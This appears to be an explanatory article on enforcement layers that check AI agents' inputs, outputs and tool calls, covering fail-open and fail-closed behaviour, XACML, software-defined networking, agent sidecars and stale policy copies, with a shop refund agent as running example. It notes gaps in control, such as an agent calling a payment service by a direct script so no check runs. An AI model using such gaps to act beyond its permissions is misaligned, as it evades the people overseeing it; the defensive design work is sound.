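# What happens when the enforcement layer around an AI model fails or is bypassed

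## What an enforcement layer is and how it can stop enforcing

An enforcement layer is software outside an AI model that can allow, change or block the model's inputs, outputs or actions while the system runs. Developers add one because training does not make a model's behavior fully reliable, and because an agent (a model that acts through tools such as a database or a payment service) can take irreversible actions. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI advice in industrial settings, describes a growing body of work on such layers. Their shared principle is to separate the component that generates an action from the trusted component that decides whether to allow it.

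The enforcement layer can crash, slow down or lose its network connection, and some actions may never pass through it. Somebody has to decide what the system does in these cases. Otherwise, the error-handling code determines what happens by default.

### One request through the parts

Suppose a shop lets its AI customer-service agent refund up to 200 euros without human approval. A customer writes that a 150-euro kettle arrived broken.

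The message first reaches an enforcement point, the component on the request's path that carries out verdicts. This one guards the model's input. It sends the text to a check, which is a single test within the layer. Here the check is a classifier that looks for attempts to hijack the model. The classifier returns the verdict "allow", so the enforcement point passes the message to the model. The model then outputs a tool call, a structured request to run the refund tool with a given order number and amount.

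A second enforcement point holds that call before the tool receives it. It contains no refund rules, so it sends a description of the call (who, which action, which order) to a decision point. The decision point has a copy of the policy, which the shop's staff wrote and keep in the policy source, and it fetches the price paid from the order database. The refund amount matches that price and is under the limit, so the verdict is "allow". The enforcement point releases the call and the payment service moves the money. The model then writes a confirmation, and a last check scans it for other customers' data before it goes out.

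These parts are older than language models. XACML, an access-control standard from the standards body OASIS, has a policy enforcement point and a policy decision point, plus an administration point that creates policy and an information point that supplies missing facts. The data flow in OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) runs in much the same order as the refund. The standard uses a common format between the parts so that policy writers don't have to write the same rule separately for each web server, mail program and remote-access gateway that contains an enforcement point. Network engineers make a related split between a control plane that sets the rules and a data plane that applies them.

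Some enforcement layers don't need a separate decision service. The gate in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) consists of small Python tests on a tool's arguments and the state of the database. A gate like this can't fail because a remote decision point is unreachable, but when a rule changes, someone still has to update the code everywhere it runs.

### Where the layer can sit

The refund passed an input filter, a tool-call gate and an output filter. A fourth common place for a check is a network gateway between the agent and the outside services it calls. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) surveyed the products in use. NeMo Guardrails and LlamaFirewall screen a model's inputs and outputs. Agentgateway, Envoy AI Gateway and Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit check traffic between tool servers and the harness, the program that runs the model and executes its tool calls. Other controls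 work inside the harness or in the operating-system kernel.

The consequences of a failure depend on which check fails. If the input filter fails, the model reads unscreened text, but later checks still apply before its output has any effect. If the output filter fails, a person may read something harmful or private. The tool-call gate is often the last check before an agent transfers money or deletes a file. According to *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026), the runtime layer for agents usually attaches around the tool-call boundary, because the system can still inspect an action there before it has outside effects.

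A check's position also limits what it can examine. Toyoda and colleagues point out that a control can evaluate only the actions that pass through it. A gateway receives the full content of a tool request but misses whatever the agent does by another route. A kernel monitor records nearly everything the agent's processes do, but without the content. *Kairos* (2026), a design for a monitor on the host machine's input and output, notes the same limit in monitors at the tool-call level, which cover only the actions that an agent declares.

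### How enforcement stops

Enforcement can stop in five ways, and they look quite different from the enforcement point. The examples continue the refund case.

| What goes wrong | Example | What the enforcement point receives |
|---|---|---|
| The check crashes or never starts | The decision service died overnight, or the agent began work before the service had loaded | A refused connection, or nothing |
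| The check times out | The order database is slow, and the time limit passes before a verdict arrives | Nothing in time, perhaps a verdict too late to use |
| The check returns an error or unreadable output | A classifier built on a language model returns a paragraph of reasoning in place of "allow" or "deny" | A reply without a usable verdict |
| The policy is missing or out of date | The decision point has no refund rule, or still has last month's limit of 500 euros | A notice that no rule applies, or a normal-looking verdict |
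| The request never reaches the layer | The agent runs a script that calls the payment service directly | Nothing, because the enforcement point is not on the path |

A crash, a timeout and a garbled reply all leave evidence that software can act on. An outdated policy may leave none, because the verdict still arrives promptly and in the right format, and only the policy's age would reveal the problem. The last row describes a bypass, in which a request or action takes effect without passing the enforcement point. A bypass may leave no sign of a problem in the layer's own logs.

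All five differ from a working check that returns the wrong verdict. If a classifier reads a hijacking attempt and returns "allow", the remedy is a better classifier or a stricter threshold. Neither helps when the classifier returns nothing, because even one that catches 99 percent of attacks when it runs catches none while it is down. What happens to requests during that time depends on the rule, if any, that someone wrote beforehand.

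### Fail-open and fail-closed

A check is fail-open if the system lets a request or action go ahead when no verdict is available, and fail-closed if the system stops it.

"Fail-open" and "fail-closed" describe what a check does when it stops working, so a fail-open check can be stricter in normal operation than a fail-closed one. Each term applies to a single check at a single enforcement point, so the shop could make its refund check fail-closed and its check on the politeness of replies fail-open.

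Both settings work only if some component is still running to apply them. If the enforcement point itself stops running, the outcome depends on how calls are routed. Calls stop if they all have to pass through that process, but if the harness only consults it and continues after an error, they go through regardless of what the configuration file specified. Neither setting matters in a bypass, because no component requests a verdict.

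XACML treats the missing verdict most explicitly. Its decision point returns one of four answers: "Permit", "Deny", "NotApplicable" (it has no policy that applies to the request) or "Indeterminate" (it could not evaluate the request). OASIS lists causes for "Indeterminate" that match several rows of the table, including missing facts, network errors while retrieving policies, and syntax errors in the request or the policy. ACAL 1.0, a later draft standard from the same OASIS committee, keeps all four answers.

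What happens next depends on the enforcement point, and the standard defines three kinds. A deny-biased enforcement point grants access only on "Permit", while a permit-biased one refuses access only on "Deny". The standard doesn't define what a base enforcement point does on "Indeterminate" or "NotApplicable", so a buyer who knows only that a product has a base XACML enforcement point can't tell what it will do in an outage. The standard is also inconsistent, because a note in its non-binding security chapter describes every enforcement point as denying access without an explicit "Permit", and cites as support the section that defines the permit-biased kind.

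Bias applies to obligations as well as outages. An obligation is an operation that the enforcement point must perform along with the verdict, such as writing an audit record. A deny-biased enforcement point refuses access if it cannot discharge the obligation attached to a "Permit". A permit-biased one denies access only if it can discharge the obligations attached to a "Deny". Read literally, this rule means that if the verdict is "deny, and write an audit record" and the audit log is down, the enforcement point grants access.

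The standard's "Indeterminate" result also cannot report a crash of the decision point, because a crashed decision point sends no messages. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), a newer standard for the traffic between the decision point and the enforcement point, separates these cases. If evaluation succeeds, the decision is either true or false. If the whole exchange fails, the enforcement point gets an ordinary web error code and no decision, so it needs its own rule for what to do. If one evaluation in a batch fails, the decision defaults to false and can include an error note. This default is fail-closed, but an enforcement point that reads only the true-or-false value cannot distinguish a refusal from a malfunction.

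A failure can also cause the decision point to send the enforcement point a wrong verdict. In XACML, a policy writer can mark a fact as required, so that its absence produces "Indeterminate". By default, though, a missing fact counts as an empty set of values, and evaluation continues. OASIS warns about rules of the form "permit access unless the person is a credit risk". If the credit database is unavailable, the decision point may find nothing against the person and return "Permit". A fail-closed enforcement point doesn't prevent this, because it receives a valid "Permit" and carries it out.

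### Why "fail-safe" misleads

People often use "fail-safe" and "fail-secure" for the same pair of behaviors, but the terms can be misleading, as door locks show. An electric strike is the part of a door frame that holds or releases the latch. A fail-safe strike needs current to stay locked, so a power cut unlocks the door. A fail-secure strike needs current to unlock, so a power cut leaves the door locked, although people inside can typically still get out with the mechanical handle. An unlocked door is safe for people escaping a fire, but it leaves the stock on the shelves unsecured.

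Lock fitters use "fail-safe" to mean fail-open. In computer security, "fail-safe defaults" means nearly the opposite, that there is no access unless something grants it. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates this with a store's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to enter and insiders may use only in emergencies. The example works because a door's designers can treat entry and exit differently. "Fail-open" and "fail-closed" avoid the confusion because they describe what happens to the request, without specifying whom that protects.

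### The older design rules

Two works from the 1970s supply most of the rules that designers still apply to enforcement layers. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the work of an expert panel for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel assumed that a legitimate user might be malicious and write programs to defeat the controls. It proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what that user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough to analyze and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

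Anderson illustrated what these requirements exclude with the HIS 635, a commercial computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each program to its own area of memory. But programs read and wrote files by calling the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement suspended, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system could not itself serve as the monitor because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. The panel's rule for such cases applies directly to AI agents. If the check does not apply to some group of programs, those programs count as part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same standard.

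Strictly speaking, a fail-open check violates the "always invoked" requirement each time it fails. The panel did not weigh that against the disruption of stopping work, because it assumed hardware that works properly or tolerates faults. It conceded that nobody could yet guarantee fault tolerance, and judged that the problem had had little effect on security apart from a few isolated incidents. An AI system that depends on a remote classifier for every message cannot as easily assume that the classifier will always be working.

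Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gave eight design principles, which they offered as warnings rather than absolute rules. Under one of them, complete mediation, the system checks every access to every object for authority. This is close to Anderson's second requirement, but it adds two points that bear on failures. The checks extend to startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when they are most likely to be absent. Designers should also be skeptical of reusing earlier verdicts to save time, because the authority behind them may have changed. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which presents a control for agents that use downloadable skills, takes its criteria from Anderson and from Saltzer and Schroeder and claims no novelty in the principles.

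Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system denies access unless a rule permits it. This applies even when nothing has failed. Suppose the shop connects a new tool that issues gift cards, and nobody writes a rule for it. A fail-closed setting wouldn't apply, because every component is working, but under fail-safe defaults the system would still refuse the call. XACML calls this case "NotApplicable". OASIS recommends a policy that turns it into "Deny", and notes that many web servers treat it as permission. That is risky when the same thing can be written in several ways, as a web address can, because a request that doesn't match the rule forbidding it gets through.

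Saltzer and Schroeder defended the principle on the grounds that some mistakes are easier to notice than others. A faulty mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse legitimate requests, which users soon complain about, while a faulty one that excludes tends to let things through, which may go unnoticed in normal use. A content classifier in front of a language model usually works by exclusion, so text passes unless the classifier flags it. If the classifier crashes, code that checks only for a flag will pass everything, so the developer has to deliberately make the system fail closed. A list of permitted tools tends to fail closed already, since an empty list permits nothing.

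## What software-defined networking teaches about separating policy from enforcement

Rules stored at each enforcement point still work when a remote decision point is down, but a company with a thousand agents won't want to update a thousand copies by hand. Network engineers had the same problem with switches, the devices that pass data between the machines on a network. Their solution, software-defined networking, puts the policy in one central program called the controller. The controller turns the policy into simple rules, and each switch applies its rules to every packet, a small block of data whose header gives its source and destination. The controller is the control plane, and the switches form the data plane.

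Designers of AI enforcement layers have begun to copy the way software-defined networking separates policy from enforcement. Research on these networks shows what happens when the controller disappears, and which policies a network can't enforce without it.

### SANE and Ethane

In the early 2000s, a typical company network controlled access with a mix of firewalls, router filters and virtual sub-networks. The rules often referred to physical ports and addresses, so they broke when a machine moved. *SANE* (Casado, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2006) proposed replacing these with one controller. In SANE, a newly connected machine can reach only the controller. To contact a file server, it first logs in and requests access. If the policy allows the connection, the controller returns a capability, which is an encrypted description of the exact path from that machine to that server. The machine attaches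 the capability to every packet. The switches hold no policy. Each one decrypts the layer meant for it, checks that the capability is still valid, and reads where to send the packet next.

To protect against losing a controller, SANE runs several, each able to grant routes independently. If they all go down, machines that already hold a capability can use it until it expires, but no machine can get a new one. Because a capability lasts only a few minutes, all traffic between machines stops within that time, which makes SANE fail-closed with a delay. During the delay, nobody can cut off a misbehaving machine in the normal way, because a switch accepts a revocation only if a controller has signed it.

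SANE required a company to replace its whole network at once. *Ethane* (Casado, Freedman and colleagues, 2007) kept the central controller but worked with unmodified computers, and a company could install it one switch at a time. An Ethane switch has a table of flows, where a flow is a series of packets with the same header fields, such as one download. If a packet matches an entry, the switch follows that entry. Otherwise it sends the packet to the controller, which checks the policy, picks a path and writes an entry into every switch along it. The rest of the flow then passes without involving the controller. Ethane ran at Stanford for four months with more than 300 machines.

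An Ethane switch that loses its controller can keep forwarding the flows in its table but can't start new ones. Its entries time out only after a period without traffic, whereas SANE's capabilities expire at a fixed time. A busy connection could therefore outlast the outage, even if it belongs to an employee whose access the company withdrew ten minutes after the controller failed. But if a cable breaks, the switch deletes every entry that used it and sends the affected packets to the controller for a new route, so without a controller even permitted connections stop.

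Casado and colleagues described three ways to have another controller ready. A cold standby has the policy and the list of registered machines but no record of who is logged in, so everyone has to log in again when it takes over. A warm standby also copies the logins, and at worst loses the latest ones. With full replication, several controllers share the work all the time. A standby decision point for AI agents likewise needs more than a copy of the policy if its verdicts also depend on facts that change by the minute, such as which user an agent is acting for.

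Ethane could be stricter about new flows when its controller was down than when it was running. In a published version of the Stanford policy, the last line allows any flow that no earlier rule covers. That line exists only on the controller, so without the controller, new flows that it would have allowed are blocked.

### OpenFlow's two failure modes

Ethane's designers later ported it to commodity switching chips, according to *Rethinking enterprise network control*. OpenFlow, a protocol that grew out of the same research, standardized the messages a controller uses to write entries into a switch's table, so one controller could manage switches from different manufacturers.

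The OpenFlow switch specification also covers what a switch does when it loses contact with its controller. In version 1.0 (2009), such a switch deleted its normal entries and used a separate set marked for emergencies. Few manufacturers adopted this, and version 1.1 (2011) replaced it with two simpler modes.

In "fail secure mode", the switch handles packets that match its table entries as before, but drops any packet it would have sent to the controller. Entries still expire on schedule. An idle timeout removes an entry after a period without matching packets, and a hard timeout removes it at a fixed age. An entry with neither stays indefinitely. Whoever sets the timeouts therefore also determines how long traffic keeps flowing during an outage. With permanent entries, the network can run for days on the last rules it received. If every entry has a hard timeout of five minutes and unmatched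 packets go to the controller, all traffic stops within five minutes.

Expiry can also let traffic through, so it is safe only if whatever applies afterwards is at least as strict. Suppose a switch has a permanent, low-priority entry that forwards everything addressed to a database, and a temporary, higher-priority entry that drops packets from one infected laptop. If the controller has failed and can't renew the temporary entry, that entry expires, and the laptop's packets match the broader entry and reach the database.

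In "fail standalone mode", the switch stops following the controller's rules and works as an ordinary Ethernet switch or router, which forwards packets wherever it can. Usually only hybrid switches, which can work either way, offer this mode. Connections keep working, but machines that the controller had kept apart may now be able to communicate.

A switch that starts before reaching a controller also begins in one of these modes. In fail secure mode it may have an empty table and forward nothing, so a restart during an outage can stop traffic that would otherwise have continued.

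The names are misleading here too. Fail standalone is fail-open, and fail secure is fail-closed only for packets that need a new decision. For other packets, fail secure amounts to running on a last-known-good policy, so any permissive rules stay in effect.

### What a divided network cannot enforce

Enforcement can weaken even if no controller crashes. Large networks have several controllers, each in charge of its own group of switches, and they often communicate over a separate management network. If that network splits, the controllers lose contact with each other while packets still travel between their switches. *CAP for Networks* (Panda, Scott and colleagues, 2013) examined which policies a network can enforce in this state.

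The title refers to the CAP theorem about databases. Roughly, when the machines holding copies of a database lose contact with each other, the database can't both keep its answers consistent and respond to every request. In the network version, availability means a packet arrives if a physical path exists and the policy doesn't forbid it. Correctness means the network obeys the policy. Partition tolerance means the network keeps operating through a split.

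The difficulty is that policies name machines, while switches match addresses, and a machine's address can change when the machine moves. A controller can look up addresses only for machines in its own group, so it depends on other controllers for the rest.

In the slides for their talk, Panda and colleagues give an example in which the policy forbids machine A to communicate with machine B. Both start under controller 1, which can block traffic between them. The controllers then lose contact with each other, and B moves to a switch under controller 2, where it gets the address 10.1.2.1. Machine D, which A may contact, is at 10.1.2.2. Controller 1 can no longer determine which address under controller 2 belongs to B, so it must either let A's packets through, when some may reach B, or block them all and cut A off from D as well. Controller 2 can't solve the problem either, because it has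 B's new address but can't confirm that A is still at its old one.

The general proof works the same way. Suppose some method always gave controller 1 the correct address of a machine in controller 2's group. During the split, that machine's address changes from *a*₀ to *a*₁. Controller 1 isn't notified, so it can't distinguish this case from one where the address changed to *a*₂ or stayed at *a*₀. The method must return the same answer in all three cases, so it is wrong in at least two of them. Enforcing a policy that names machines in two groups requires knowing such an address, so no controller program can guarantee correctness, availability and partition tolerance together for these policies.

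Giving up one of the three is easy. A network can avoid ever breaking the policy by sending nothing between the two groups (fail-closed), or avoid ever losing a permitted packet by letting everything through (fail-open). Within this model, no program can avoid this choice.

Panda and colleagues applied the result to tenant isolation, which keeps the customers of a shared data center apart. They also applied it to policies that force traffic through a middlebox, a device such as a virus scanner that processes the traffic. Such a policy specifies both the sender and the scanner, so the controller needs a current address for each. The middlebox is the closest network counterpart to an AI content check.

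The conditions for the problem aren't rare. The slides cite six moves per virtual machine per day, or about 480,000 a day in one data center, and the model assumes these happen without the controller's involvement. The paper also cites a study of data-center links in which more than 20 percent of failures took over five minutes to repair.

The design lessons come from changing the model's assumptions:

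- **Fixed address blocks.** If each customer has its own block of addresses, a switch can keep customers apart without looking up individual machines. The cost is less freedom in where machines can move.
- **A second route for control messages.** If controllers can also communicate over the data network, they lose contact only when that network is itself divided.
- **Labels.** If the first switch labels each packet with the sender's identity, the packet carries the missing fact with it.

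Labels on packets can't enforce every policy. To ensure that two competitors' traffic never shares a link, for example, the controllers need the same map of working links, which a sender's name on each packet doesn't provide. *SCL*, a later design for coordinating controllers by Panda, Zheng and colleagues, defines the limit more precisely. A network can guarantee a policy at all times only if each path obeys or violates it regardless of what other paths exist. Unlike shortest-path routing, isolation and forced passage meet this condition, so information carried in the packets is enough to enforce them.

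For an AI agent, the equivalent of a label would be a signed statement attached to a tool call, containing the facts that the check needs. For the broken kettle, it could state the price and the customer's identity. The enforcement point could then apply the refund limit while the order database is down. But the statement would not show whether another agent had refunded the same order after it was issued.

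### Sidecars for AI agents

*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) applies the principles of SANE and Ethane to agents. Each agent gets a sidecar, a separate program that runs alongside it and intercepts its outside actions, including tool calls, file access and messages to other agents. A gateway in the sidecar holds each action while a router sends it to one of two engines. The deterministic engine handles questions that explicit rules can settle, such as permissions and rate limits.

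The semantic engine handles actions whose acceptability depends on context. It gathers the user's intent, the current task, the sensitivity of the data and the agent's recent activity, and judges whether the action fits its purpose. The gateway then carries out the engine's decision to allow the action, deny it, modify it or hold it for human approval. A control plane that the agents can't reach distributes the rules to the sidecars but takes no part in individual decisions.

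This arrangement should survive the loss of the control plane better than Ethane does, because Ethane's controller has to approve every new flow. A sidecar that has received its policy can check new actions by itself. However, each agent still has to register at startup with the control plane, which derives the agent's permissions from its role. An agent that tries to create sub-agents during an outage could therefore be unable to register them, just as Ethane can't approve new flows when its controller is down.

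Tran and colleagues don't specify what happens when a sidecar crashes or its semantic engine returns no verdict. The limitations they discuss concern a working sidecar, such as one that an attacker deceives with false context. The omission is understandable because they offer the architecture as a starting point for research, but anyone who builds it will have to decide what happens in both cases. If the sidecar is the agent's only route to outside systems, a crash stops the agent from acting on them. Nothing in the architecture indicates whether an action goes ahead when the semantic engine returns no verdict.

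*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) specifies what happens when enforcement fails. A "reasoning plane" decides on each action, and four sets of existing controls, covering the network, identities, the machine where the agent runs, and data, carry out the decision. By default, the action doesn't proceed if any of the four can't do its part. (Tallam's "data plane" protects a company's data and is unrelated to the data plane of a network.)

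For low-stakes actions, however, a policy can make some of these controls "compensating", meaning they run in the background while the action goes ahead. If such a control fails, the system may try to reverse the action. This is fail-open with a planned repair, and Tallam acknowledges that some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be reversed.

The rule also depends on the reasoning plane working, because that component starts the reversal. Tallam places it in the agent's own process or in a sidecar so that decisions don't cross the network. In tests of a prototype with simulated controls, a decision against 32 policy clauses took about 5 to 15 microseconds on average, while a typical agent action takes at least 100 milliseconds. A timeout is unlikely at that decision speed, but the prototype was evaluating explicit rules, and a model that has to read and judge a message is much slower.

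### A gate that reverts to running the model

*You Only Need Your Transformer 25% of the Time* (Shamim, 2025) uses the networking analogy to save computation. A gate in front of a language model determines whether the model needs to run. The gate can pass a request to the model, return a stored or calculated answer, return nothing, or refuse on safety grounds. On 1,000 test prompts, the gate avoided running the model 78.1 percent of the time.

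If the gate becomes unavailable or too slow, the system can bypass it and send every request to the model. This is sensible for a cost-saving device, because users still get answers and the operator just pays more. However, the gate also issues safety refusals, so bypassing it leaves only the model's own refusals and any separate filters. A designer could avoid this by letting the cost decision fail open and giving the safety decision to another check. Shamim notes that the gate can work alongside separate safety filters.

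A bypass also increases the load on the model. With the gate working, 219 of the 1,000 test prompts reached the model, so a gate failure would multiply its traffic by about 4.6 if the mix of requests stayed the same. If the operator had bought only enough servers for the reduced load, the fallback could itself cause an outage.

Shamim calls the gate a control plane, although it sits on the path of every request. Tran and colleagues use the same term for a component that is never on that path. A buyer therefore learns little about outages from hearing that a product has a control plane. Knowing which components must respond before a request can proceed is more useful.

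### Where the analogy breaks

A switch can work alone because its task is small. It compares a few header fields with a table, and all packets in a flow have the same values in those fields, so one decision applies to the whole flow. An agent's messages are less regular. Even if one email to a supplier is permitted, the next email to the same address might contain a customer's medical history. Judging that email requires reading its text, which in practice means another call to a model.

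In Tran and colleagues' architecture, the control plane can send a sidecar the semantic policy and a list of approved models, but the sidecar still needs one of those models to apply the policy. If the model runs on a remote server, every semantic decision depends on that server, no matter how independent the sidecar is of the control plane. A model on the same machine removes the network dependency but can still crash, run out of memory or exceed its time limit.

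A short theorem in Shamim's paper shows why a rule table can't simply take over. Let φ(*x*) be the finite list of yes-or-no features of a request *x* that the rules use, such as whether it contains a certain keyword. A rule-based check computes its verdict from φ(*x*) alone, so it must treat *x*₁ and *x*₂ alike whenever φ(*x*₁) = φ(*x*₂). If only one of them should pass, the check still either passes both or blocks both.

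Shamim proves this for deciding whether to run a model. A rule that matches the words "What is" can't distinguish "What is 2+2?", which a calculator can answer, from "What is the meaning of life?" The same reasoning applies to allowing or denying an action. Controller 1 had this problem with machine B, because its information didn't include the fact that should have decided the case.

Labels can also help. Tran and colleagues propose turning norms about information into a function that takes the sender, recipient, task and data labels, and running it each time information moves. If a piece of text is labeled "medical", a simple rule can stop it from going to a restaurant. Labeling is then the hard part. A database column can have a permanent label, but an agent may paraphrase its contents in an email, and something has to recognize the paraphrase as medical. Or the system can apply the medical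 label to everything the agent writes after reading the column, which needs no model but blocks many harmless messages.

### Two rules during an outage

Suppose a company gives its staff AI assistants, each with a sidecar of this kind. The policy's rules include "no payments above 500 dollars" and "no disclosure unsuited to the context".

The sidecar can store the payment rule as a check of the tool call's amount against a 500-dollar limit. It then allows a payment of 430 dollars and denies one of 620 without contacting anything else. If the company lowers the limit while the control plane is down, the sidecar can't receive the change, so somebody has to decide how long a stored policy stays valid.

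An assistant might book a restaurant table and write that the guest needs a seat near the door because she is recovering from hip surgery. That sentence would be appropriate in a message to her physiotherapist. Tran and colleagues draw a similar contrast between a health application and a restaurant-booking service. Both recipients may be on the approved list, and there is no number to compare with a limit, so the sidecar can store the wording of the disclosure rule but not the verdicts in advance.

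| What is down | Payment rule | Disclosure rule |
|---|---|---|
| The control plane | The sidecar applies its stored limit | The semantic engine still judges each message by the stored policy |
| The semantic engine | No effect | No verdict for any message that needs judgment |
| The whole sidecar | No verdict | No verdict |

When only the semantic engine is down, the sidecar could block all messages that need judgment or let them all through. It could also apply a stricter rule that needs no judgment, such as allowing only bookings that consist of a date, a time and a number of guests. That rule would keep the surgery private but would also block the guest's request for wheelchair access.

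The payment rule is easy to store only because it treats each payment separately. If the company changes it to "no more than 500 dollars a day across all of a user's agents", each sidecar needs the others' spending totals. When two sidecars lose contact, they must either stop paying or risk exceeding the limit, the same choice as in the divided network. The company could give each one a fixed allowance of 250 dollars, as a network can give each customer a fixed block of addresses. But one sidecar might then refuse a 300-dollar payment on a day when the other has spent nothing.

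## Keeping enforcement running when the policy source is unreachable or sends bad data

A sidecar that loses its control plane relies on an old copy of the policy. A designer can avoid this by having the enforcement point query a remote decision point on every request, but every request then depends on the remote service.

### Querying the policy or keeping a copy

Suppose the shop's enforcement point queries a central service about every refund, and that service reads the policy source directly. If staff withdraw an agent's permission to issue refunds, the service returns "deny" on that agent's next call. But if the service goes down, the enforcement point gets no verdict on calls from any agent.

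Alternatively, the policy source can push a versioned copy of the policy to a decision point beside each enforcement point. In many products, the decision point instead downloads the copy at regular intervals, with much the same effect. When the source goes down, refunds continue under the stored rules, and problems appear later.

| If the policy source goes down | Queried policy | Pushed policy |
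|---|---|---|
| Breaks at once | Every verdict | Policy changes, including revocations |
| Breaks later | Nothing more | Restarts without a saved copy, limits that depend on shared totals, and any copy with an expiry time |
| Keeps working | Only requests that need no verdict | Decisions that need just the stored policy and facts available locally |

API7's *Offline Resilience* describes how AISIX, a gateway for AI traffic, behaves when it can't reach its configuration source. A running gateway holds its latest accepted configuration in memory and uses it for as long as the outage lasts. By default it doesn't save that configuration to disk, so a gateway that restarts during the outage serves nothing until it reconnects. Earlier versions did save it by default, so an operator who upgrades without changing the setting loses this protection.

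Budgets fail differently because AISIX still has the spending rule but relies on the control plane to count the spending. If a budget ran out before the outage, AISIX keeps rejecting requests under it until its period ends. If the budget had money left, AISIX keeps admitting requests however much users spend, because the usage figures don't reach the control plane. A company can instead choose strict enforcement, which makes the gateway reject budgeted traffic once it has failed to deliver usage figures for a set grace period.

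### PayPal's gateway

Many real systems combine querying and pushing. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the gateway through which PayPal's developers and applications reach more than 100 language models. In September 2026 the gateway served over 12,000 developers and handled about 200 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process) a day. It uses two open-source programs, Envoy, a proxy that forwards network traffic, and Open Policy Agent, which evaluates written policies.

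Envoy, the enforcement point, holds each request while it queries a separate control service, which identifies the caller, gathers facts and runs the policy engine. If the control service is unavailable, Envoy rejects the request. But the control service has its own copy of the policy, so it can keep ruling on requests when the database behind it is down. Querying a nearby service on every request adds little delay. In a benchmark of the core request path, the whole gateway added a median of 4 milliseconds, and 11 milliseconds at the 99th percentile.

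The engine computes each decision as a pure function, so the result depends only on the inputs and computing it changes nothing else. If *P* is the policy and *x* the gathered facts, the verdict is *v* = *d*(*P*, *x*). For a spending decision, *x* includes the caller, the requested model, the caller's place in the organization, and the amount spent in the current day, week or month. The engine returns "allow" or "block" and identifies the limit responsible. The control service does everything else, such as fetching the facts beforehand and updating the counters afterwards.

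This separation makes decisions repeatable. When PayPal replaced an older policy engine, engineers ran both engines side by side and tested that they gave identical decisions. A stored policy can't make up for other missing data. If the spending counters are unavailable, the engine has *P* but lacks part of *x*. PayPal covers one such gap by including a snapshot of the organization chart with the policy, for use when the staff directory is unavailable. Someone who changed teams after the snapshot could then temporarily have the old team's access.

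### From a saved change to an enforced one

At PayPal, an administrator saves a policy change to a database. A process then builds a bundle, a single package that contains the policy, data about who may use which model, and the organization snapshot. Each bundle has a version tag. The replicas (identical running copies) of the decision service poll for updates by sending the tag of the bundle they have, and they download a new one only if the tag has changed. They then switch to the new policy without restarting.

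If a policy reload fails, the replica keeps using the most recent valid copy, called the last-known-good policy. Open Policy Agent's *Bundles* describes the same behavior for signed bundles. The engine checks the signature and every file's contents, and if any check fails, it keeps the existing bundle and reports the error. Replicas poll at different times, so two of them can briefly apply different versions of the policy.

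A newly started replica has no earlier policy in memory, so if its first bundle doesn't compile, PayPal's engine doesn't serve requests. Sasidharan and colleagues consider this safer than starting with a bad configuration and routing requests incorrectly. But a bad bundle that is harmless to running replicas can stop new ones from starting, so an operator who responds to the error by restarting everything could cause an outage. Open Policy Agent can reduce this risk by saving the last active bundle to disk, but an operator has to enable that option.

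PayPal's management interface reports the saved revision separately from the enforced one, so an administrator who revokes someone's access can see that revision 42 is in the database while the gateway still applies revision 41. Confirmation that a replica received the update wouldn't show that the update was being enforced. In Envoy's *xDS REST and gRPC protocol*, which covers how Envoy receives its own configuration, an acknowledgement means only that each item was valid in isolation and that the proxy will try to apply it, which can still fail.

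### Starting without the policy

Other products start anyway. Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* covers Claude Code, a coding agent that usually runs on a developer's own computer. A company can set rules for Claude Code, such as a list of forbidden commands, which it fetches at startup and then every hour. If a fetch fails, Claude Code normally uses the rules it saved earlier. If the computer has never fetched any, Claude Code normally starts without them and shows a warning in interactive sessions.

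A company can make Claude Code exit instead by turning on a setting called `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh`. If that setting comes from the server, a new computer won't have it at first launch, when it matters most. Administrators who want the first launch to fail closed have to install the setting on the computer beforehand.

Products also differ in how they treat a partly invalid update. Open Policy Agent rejects the whole bundle if verification fails. Claude Code generally drops the invalid entries and applies the rest, although some invalid settings fall back to a stricter value. Rejecting everything can delay an urgent revocation because of a typo elsewhere in the file. Dropping only the invalid entries applies the revocation, but if the typo is in a rule that forbids something, that rule is lost. Falling back to a stricter value avoids both problems if the developer has defined one for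 that setting.

### How long to trust an old copy

A revoked permission stays in effect in each copy of the policy until that copy is refreshed or expires. Normally this takes at most one polling interval plus the time to build and load the new version. During an outage it can take much longer, so some designers give the copy an expiry time.

Sasidharan and colleagues don't give a polling interval or expiry time for PayPal's bundles, so the numbers here are invented. The shop's decision point polls every 30 seconds, and its copy expires one hour after the last successful poll. Just after staff revoke one agent's permission to issue refunds, the policy source becomes unreachable for two hours.

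| Time | Event | Enforced if expiry fails closed | Enforced if expiry fails open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00:00 | A poll succeeds | Revision 41 | Revision 41 |
| 9:00:10 | Staff revoke the agent's permission and save revision 42 | Revision 41, so the agent can still issue refunds | Revision 41, so the agent can still issue refunds |
| 9:00:20 | The policy source becomes unreachable | Revision 41 | Revision 41 |
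| 9:00:30 | The next poll fails, as do all later ones | Revision 41 | Revision 41 |
| 10:00:00 | The copy expires | No agent can issue refunds | Any agent can issue any refund |
| 11:00:20 | The policy source returns | No agent can issue refunds | Any agent can issue any refund |
| 11:00:30 | A poll succeeds | Revision 42 | Revision 42 |

The expiry rule needs its own fail-open or fail-closed choice because an expired policy neither allows nor denies a request. Failing open is worse than having no expiry because it removes the 200-euro refund limit at 10:00. Without an expiry, the revoked agent could have issued refunds until 11:00:30, but only up to that limit.

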